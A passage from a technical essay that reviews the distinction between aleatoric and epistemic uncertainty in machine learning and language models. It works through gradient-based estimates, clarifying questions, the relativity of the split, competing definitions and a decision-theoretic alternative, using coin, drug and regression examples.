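The gap between the last two rows shows that the main weakness is finding the ambiguity. The dataset's ambiguities are often subtle, and some become clear only after reading Wikipedia. On instructions that Hou and colleagues made obviously ambiguous, model-written clarifications scored 0.813.

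The method also fails on "Name a city in France", but for a different reason. The request is clear, so clarifying it doesn't change the answers, and the method counts all 2 bits of uncertainty as epistemic. This follows from Hou and colleagues' stated assumption that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They rely mainly on the aleatoric part and accept that the other part doesn't match the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty.

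### Gradients in place of an ensemble

A posterior over the weights would apply to both French questions, if anyone could compute it. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, approximate its effect with one network. Let p be the probability the model gives to its answer, and let g be the gradient, which lists how fast p changes as each weight changes. If the weights vary slightly around their trained values, with covariance matrix Σ, then

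Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

Estimating Σ requires the training data, which language model developers rarely publish. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights are independent and equally uncertain. The epistemic estimate is then proportional to the sum of the squared entries of g, and the aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). Computing both takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the method ran 46 to 107 times faster than methods that sample extra answers.

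The assumption removes what distinguishes the fresh coin from the worn one. Suppose a model has one weight w for each coin and forecasts heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At a forecast of 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for either coin, so both get an epistemic estimate of 0.0625. The true variances are 0.083 for the fresh coin and 0.00025 for the worn one.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that large networks are different because the training data constrain only a few directions in the space of weights, and a common prior determines the rest. They also argue that estimating Σ from other text can be worse than assuming equal uncertainty in every direction. On a classifier of newsgroup posts, the equal-uncertainty assumption ranked inputs almost as the full covariance did, with a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for covariances estimated from posts on a single subject. On small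 artificial classification problems, the rank correlation with a slow, accurate posterior sampler ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. It fell for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights, far fewer than the billions in language models.

On actual questions, the epistemic estimate predicted mistakes poorly. Averaged over four language models, its AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct was 0.52 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Combining it with the aleatoric estimate gave 0.63 on TruthfulQA, the best result there. On TriviaQA, asking the model whether its own answer was true did better, at 0.69. The two estimates have different, unknown scales, so their ratio doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is larger.

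Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, apply the same estimates to the long intermediate text that many models write before answering. At each token they compute three quantities: the gradient-based epistemic estimate, p(1 − p), and the entropy of the next-token forecast. They do this once for the next token and once for the model's final answer. A simple classifier then uses 30 numbers, taken from the averages and trends of these six series, to predict whether the final answer is right.

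They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen 3 and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. On school mathematics problems, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807, and it reached up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, its AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799.

Wrong answers had higher aleatoric estimates than right ones. Their epistemic estimates were mostly higher too for the individual steps, but lower for the final answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues suggest that the models take poorly supported steps towards a wrong answer that resembles their training data. If so, a low epistemic estimate is not good evidence that an answer is right. But this interpretation assumes that the weights are equally uncertain, which they accept nobody can strictly verify at this scale. The aleatoric series alone predicted mistakes slightly better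 than the epistemic ones. The classifier had learned from examples marked right or wrong, so its success is not evidence that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is correct.

### When the model can ask a question back

Unlike a photo classifier, which has to work with the photo it gets, a chatbot asked about "this country" can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that this ability breaks down the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Given only the conversation so far, uncertainty about the correct answer is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, because no amount of training would reveal which country the user has in mind. It is also reducible, and therefore epistemic, because one more question would remove it. Adapting a point from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen,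 they treat the uncertainty as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and as aleatoric from then on. In a separate position paper, quoted in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Kirchhof and colleagues say that in open-ended, interactive tasks the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning".

Their blog post also gives the natural reply that the split still holds for a fixed prompt x. When the model asks a question, the user's answer turns x into a longer conversation, which is a different input with its own answer distribution. The aleatoric uncertainty at x stays the same, just as a blurred photograph stays ambiguous after someone takes a sharper one. This reply is correct by definition, but an agent choosing between answering and asking needs to know how much the longer conversation would help, and the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at x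 don't measure that.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to count all uncertainty as epistemic if some available experiment could reduce it. The experiment may be a clarifying question, a search or a differently worded prompt, as well as a change to the model's weights. If C is what the experiment would reveal, the reducible part is the expected fall in entropy:

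I(y; C | x) = H(y | x) − E[H(y | x, C)]

Suppose a user asks for the president of "this country", and the model assigns equal probability to France and a small island state. It is certain of the French president's name but splits its probability equally between two names for the island's. The three names then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. Asking which country the user means would leave 0.5 bits on average, a gain of 1 bit. Looking up the island's president without asking would leave 1 bit, a gain of 0.5 bits. The model should therefore ask first, and then search only if the user means the island.

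Under this definition, Hou and colleagues mislabel their disagreement term, since they call the uncertainty aleatoric and then suggest reducing it by asking the user. The formula is the same under either label. In the usual sense, a high epistemic estimate means that the model needs more training data, but under this wider definition it may only mean that the user was vague. The separate gains for each experiment are therefore more useful than their total, which could hide this difference.

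Other researchers drop the two-way split and sort uncertainty by its source. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* separates ambiguous input, missing knowledge and the randomness of sampling. *Why Don't You Know?* replaces sampling randomness with the variety of valid answers, because each of its three sources calls for a different response. The model should ask the user if the input is ambiguous, look the answer up or abstain if it lacks knowledge, and answer if there are several valid answers.

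All of these proposals need a model that can recognise when a question is ambiguous. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model simulate the possible clarifications, so a model that never considers a second reading will estimate that asking has no value. Current evidence suggests that this failure is common. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* hardly ever asked for clarification, although the vague questions could not be answered without it.

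## Is the split a fact about the world or a choice of the modeller?

A chatbot that can ask a follow-up question can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Engineers had the same difficulty classifying uncertainty long before chatbots. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller expects to be able to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise, so two people can classify the same uncertainty differently.

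### A new measurement turns noise into ignorance

Suppose a drug has worked for 5,000 of 10,000 patients, and nothing in the records distinguishes the patients it helped from the rest. A Bayesian classifier predicts a 50% chance that the drug will work for the next patient, with 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. Then a laboratory develops a test for a gene variant that half the population carries. The test shows that the next patient is a carrier, but nobody knows yet that the drug always works for carriers and never for anyone else.

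| What the hospital knows | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No gene test exists | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The patient is a carrier, but no earlier patient took the test | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| The drug worked for all 10 carriers tested so far | 0.363 | 0.051 |
| The drug worked for all 1,000 carriers tested so far | 0.0108 | 0.0006 |

The second row assumes that every success rate among carriers is equally plausible, as for the fresh coin. The patients and the forecast are the same as in the first row, but more than a quarter of the uncertainty has moved from aleatoric to epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect this whenever a learner gets an extra feature. Aleatoric uncertainty falls because the classes overlap less, and epistemic uncertainty rises because the larger problem needs more data.

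Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view explains the example. Before the test existed, the hospital's statistician would have called the doubt aleatory, while the laboratory working on the test would have called it epistemic, on the same day and with the same records. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the split as a decision about "where to stop refining". Even a coin toss is noise only to someone who doesn't measure it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that a person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance.

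If calling uncertainty "reducible" or "irreducible" only reports what the modeller expects, the label can't be mistaken. But the statistician who saw no way to reduce the doubt was wrong, and a user who asks whether the uncertainty is reducible wants to know about the drug, not about the statistician's plans.

Some writers go further and treat all uncertainty as a state of mind. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper about fine-tuning arguments, describes every probability as a rational degree of belief, whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from chance. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster thinks the order of an endless series of tosses carries no information, the forecaster's probabilities are exactly those of somebody who believes in one unknown chance of heads θ and spreads belief over its possible values. The second-order distribution Q over θ therefore follows from the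 forecaster's beliefs about sequences of tosses, and nobody has to decide whether the coin really has a chance of heads. The split is then as subjective as those beliefs, but it isn't an additional choice.

### Does fixing the problem settle the matter?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen with approval but draw a milder conclusion. They argue that the two uncertainties depend on a context made up of the inputs, the possible labels, the class of models the learner may choose from, and the process that generates the data. Adding the gene test changes the inputs, so it creates a new problem with a new split. Within one problem, the share of patients with a given description for whom the drug works is a fact about the population, whatever the modeller intends. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) also defines aleatoric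 uncertainty through the probability of the outcome given the inputs, independently of any particular machine-learning model.

A wrong model class is a hard test for this answer. Suppose the drug works only for patients who carry exactly one of two variants, A and B, and the four combinations are equally common. The records include both test results, and the model is a logistic regression with one weight per variant. Raising the weight on A improves the forecast for patients with A alone and worsens it equally for patients with both. With any number of records, the model's best forecast is 50% for every patient, although the two test results determine the outcome.

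There are two ways to classify the resulting 1 bit of uncertainty:

- If aleatoric uncertainty is the risk that the best model in the class still has with unlimited data, the whole bit is aleatoric. The same follows for anyone who requires epistemic uncertainty to vanish as data accumulate.
- If aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in the true outcomes, it is zero here, and the whole bit is epistemic.

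Hüllermeier and Waegeman take the second position, because a richer model class would remove the error. But they also say that quantifying doubt about the model class isn't feasible in practice, and they assume that the class contains the truth. They regard this as safe for neural networks, which can represent almost anything. By their definition, the regression's one bit of uncertainty is epistemic, yet a posterior over its weights concentrates on weights that forecast 50%, and the usual formulas then classify the bit as aleatoric. A doctor who believed this would stop looking for an explanation, even though adding the product of A and B as a term in the regression would make every forecast right with no new data.

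The first definition is still useful because it gives the correct answer to whether more records would help this model. Alamri and colleagues separate the two questions by subtracting the true uncertainty from that of the best model in the class. The gap is 1 bit here. They prove that the model class is wrong whenever the gap isn't zero. The class can also be wrong when the gap is zero, since a forecast of 0.3 has the same uncertainty as a true probability of 0.7.

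Even with a correct model class, more data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the single-variant example, suppose doctors already know that the variant decides the outcome, but not whether it makes the drug work or fail. For a carrier, their belief about the probability of response is split evenly between 0 and 1, so the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. Records of patients who weren't tested for the variant can't reduce it, because half of them will respond either way, while one tested patient would remove it completely. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, by Robin Young, uses a construction of this form to prove that epistemic uncertainty can't both equal the mutual information and be the part that vanishes with more training data, although both statements are common. The uncertainty can also persist when some records include test results. If each record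 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one, the expected epistemic uncertainty after 1,000 records is still 0.37 bits.

The natural defence is to read "reducible" as reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Young replies that this abandons the definition people use and makes reducibility depend on how the data are gathered. Young therefore wants three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove.

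In another of Young's examples, uncertainty changes from aleatoric to epistemic while its amount stays the same. Someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and asks for a forecast of the second. Learning how the first landed would not help, so the mutual information between them is zero. Then a witness reports that the coins match. The second coin is as uncertain as before, but seeing the first would now reveal it, so the whole bit has become epistemic relative to the first coin.

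Defenders of the split have largely accepted this kind of relativity. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sale, Kotelevskii and others argues that the split is relative to a stated modelling set-up, and that its alleged failures are failures of particular mathematical frameworks. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The modeller chooses how to describe the patients, which model class to use and how to collect data. Once those choices are made, how far the uncertainty falls is a matter of fact, and the modeller can be wrong about it.

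### One word, many definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues list nine schools of thought about the two terms. They consider relativity a smaller issue than the contradictions between several of these schools, which they say remain even when the problem is fixed. The table below applies six of the definitions to two of the cases above.

| Epistemic uncertainty is ... | Regression stuck at 50% | Variant decides, direction unknown |
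|---|---|---|
| the number of models that still fit | almost none | almost none (two are left) |
| disagreement among those models | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| distance from the training data | low | high |
| the total minus the risk of the best model in the class | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| the total minus the noise in the true outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| whatever the modeller means to reduce | depends on the plan | depends on the plan |

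Kirchhof and colleagues add that the two estimates are strongly correlated in practice and don't always add up even in theory. For the second point they cite Gruber and colleagues, who found that the formula for a prediction interval in a linear model can't be split into a noise part and an estimation part. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the variances do add. With 25 recorded taxi trips and a noise variance of 9, the variance of a forecast error is 9 + 0.36. The interval can't be split because its width depends on the standard deviation, which is 3.06 and not 3 + 0.6. The real difficulty is that the 0.36 is the noise variance divided by 25, so we can't calculate the estimation part without estimating the noise.

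They would keep the words, which they consider useful for saying roughly what an estimate is for. (In 2024 a new preprint mentioning both terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day.) But they want researchers to begin with the sources of uncertainty and the task at hand. For language processing, they point to a list by Baan and colleagues of eleven sources, some reducible and some not. They also note that the best estimator for detecting wrong answers can differ from the best one for abstaining, which is consistent with the disagreements between benchmarks described earlier.

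One can reply that contradictory usage is a reason to define the concept rather than abandon it. Every row of the table except the last describes something definite. A list of sources also doesn't give their sizes, which a hospital would need to compare when deciding whether to spend its money on gene tests or more records.

### Does the distinction need richer mathematics?

Researchers who work on what they call epistemic AI draw nearly the opposite lesson, that the distinction is essential and ordinary probability can't adequately express it. Manchingal and colleagues give the example of drawing the ace of spades. The chance is 1/52 with a standard deck, but an unknown deck may contain duplicates or jokers, or lack some cards, and the player learns something about it from each draw. They want a learner to start from complete ignorance, reduce it using the limited evidence available, and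 express the remaining uncertainty with credal sets or similar tools. In one of their examples, an ordinary network labelled a photograph of a pug as a swing with 95% confidence, while a network of the kind they favour predicted "Arctic fox" with 33% confidence.

The pug example shows that the ordinary network was overconfident, but a single well-calibrated probability could also have been 33%. The deck example supports a second layer better than it supports sets, since a Bayesian could put a prior over possible decks. Manchingal and colleagues accept that priors over priors can represent such ignorance, and object mainly to the amount of computation they require.

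Sets don't remove the modeller's choices either, because somebody has to decide which decks are possible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses a third term, *ontological uncertainty*, for doubt about whether the chosen variables, categories and model class are adequate. Averaging over several models doesn't capture this doubt, since it covers only the models someone thought to include. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, sees no way to "doubly quantify" uncertainty about one's own modelling.

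### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) want to replace the aleatoric-epistemic view. They argue that researchers need more than its two concepts to distinguish several quantities: how uncertain the model's forecast is, how far more data would change that, how well the forecast performs, and how much real outcomes vary. These differ for the regression stuck at 50%. Its forecast has 1 bit of uncertainty, and more patients from the same population would not reduce that. Its log loss is 1 bit above the lowest possible, and the true outcomes don't vary at all given both test results. Researchers have used "aleatoric" both for the uncertainty that remains in the model after unlimited data, which is 1 bit here, and for the variation in real outcomes, which is 0.

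Their own account begins with a decision. If p is the model's forecast of an unknown z, and ℓ(a, z) is the loss from taking action a, the uncertainty in p is the expected loss of the best action:

h(p) = min over a of E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

Uncertainty here is the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under p, so the loss function determines how to measure it. It is the variance of p for guessing a number under squared error, and the entropy of p for reporting a distribution under log loss. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for giving the drug when it won't work and 3 units for withholding it when it would work. If the forecast is a 50% chance that the drug works, the expected loss is 0.5 units for giving it and 1.5 for withholding it, so the uncertainty is 0.5 units.

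This number depends only on the averaged forecast. What more data could do enters as a separate quantity, the *expected uncertainty reduction*. If pₙ is the forecast after n observations, and π is a policy for gathering m more, the reduction is

h(pₙ) − E[h(pₙ₊ₘ)]

where the average runs over the data that π would really produce. For the carrier whose variant decides the outcome in an unknown direction, a policy of collecting untested patients has a reduction of zero, and a policy of testing one patient has a reduction of 0.5 units. Letting m grow without limit divides the uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. The definition needs a loss, a learning method and a policy, and it works for any learner that turns data into a forecast, Bayesian or not.

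### Mutual information as an estimate

On this account, mutual information is an estimate of how much the forecast's entropy would fall with unlimited data. If that data would reveal the true θ, as with a coin, the entropy would fall from H(θ̄) to H(θ). Since θ is unknown, the learner averages H(θ) over its beliefs, and H(θ̄) minus that average is the mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that this is the best estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy when estimates are judged by their expected squared error under the learner's own beliefs. The estimate can still be far from the actual reduction.

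One experiment compared the mutual information with the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would really bring. It used two problems in which the exact answer is available, a fair coin with a Beta prior and a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. For each problem, it drew datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations with 50 random seeds. The error was large for small datasets and shrank as the number of observations grew.

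The sizes are easy to work out for a fair coin and a flat prior:

| Tosses seen | Heads | Mutual information (bits) | True long-run reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.197 | −0.082 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.0007 | 0 |

After one head, the learner forecasts heads with probability 2/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Unlimited tosses would bring the forecast to 1/2 and raise the uncertainty to 1 bit of entropy.

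A defender of mutual information can answer that any figure computed before the data arrive is a guess, and that mutual information is right on average if the truth is a draw from Q. Bickford Smith and colleagues also rely on a guess in practice. They accept that nobody has the true data-generating process or unlimited data, so a user must simulate future data from the model, usually for a modest m. A Bayesian with a fresh coin who simulates unlimited tosses this way expects a reduction of 0.279 bits under log loss, which equals the mutual information.

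If mutual information estimates the long-run reduction so badly, its success in choosing which inputs to label needs another explanation. In some earlier experiments, assuming that all the entropy would eventually disappear was more accurate than using the mutual information. Plain entropy should then have been the better guide to labelling, but choosing inputs by mutual information worked better. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because mutual information also estimates a short-term quantity, how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. After one head from the fair coin, the mutual information is 0.197 bits, and the next toss would reduce uncertainty about the coin by 0.123 bits on average. That is much closer to the mutual information than the long-run figure of −0.082 is. The short-term error was also smaller in their experiments.

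This fits the way active learning proceeds, a few labels at a time, but the evidence comes from two simple examples, a coin and a normal distribution, and Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that it holds generally. They recommend targeting the information a label carries about the predictions a user needs, rather than about the model's parameters, since knowledge about parameters may never affect those predictions.

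### What the replacement loses

The expected reduction measures how the model's confidence would change, and more data can improve a model's forecasts while making it less confident. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times in three tosses. A learner with a flat prior forecasts heads with probability 0.8, at an entropy of 0.72 bits and a regret of 0.32 bits. Unlimited tosses would remove the regret and raise the entropy to 1 bit. Under the definition that uses real data, the reducible uncertainty is therefore negative, even though the learner badly needs more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust a model, and that judging its performance takes outside evidence. But regret, which is what epistemic uncertainty means in several of the benchmarks above, then becomes a separate quantity that can't be computed from the model alone.

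Alamri and colleagues object that the account covers the effect of more data but not of other remedies, such as a larger model. For the regression stuck at 50%, more patients from the same population would be expected to reduce the uncertainty by practically nothing, although a better model would remove the full bit of uncertainty. Their version has separate terms for computing, data and model capacity, and pairs each change in uncertainty with a change in distance from the truth. The pairing matters because, when they trained networks on only 200 examples, confidence rose steadily with network width, but the forecasts were closest to the truth at an intermediate width.

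People can also use the old vocabulary with less information. A company that releases a general image classifier doesn't know what its customers will decide, how serious their mistakes will be, or which data they could collect, so it can't compute an expected reduction for them. It can publish a second-order prediction and leave that calculation to the customer. The replacement also needs something like a second-order prediction, because simulating future data requires joint predictions.
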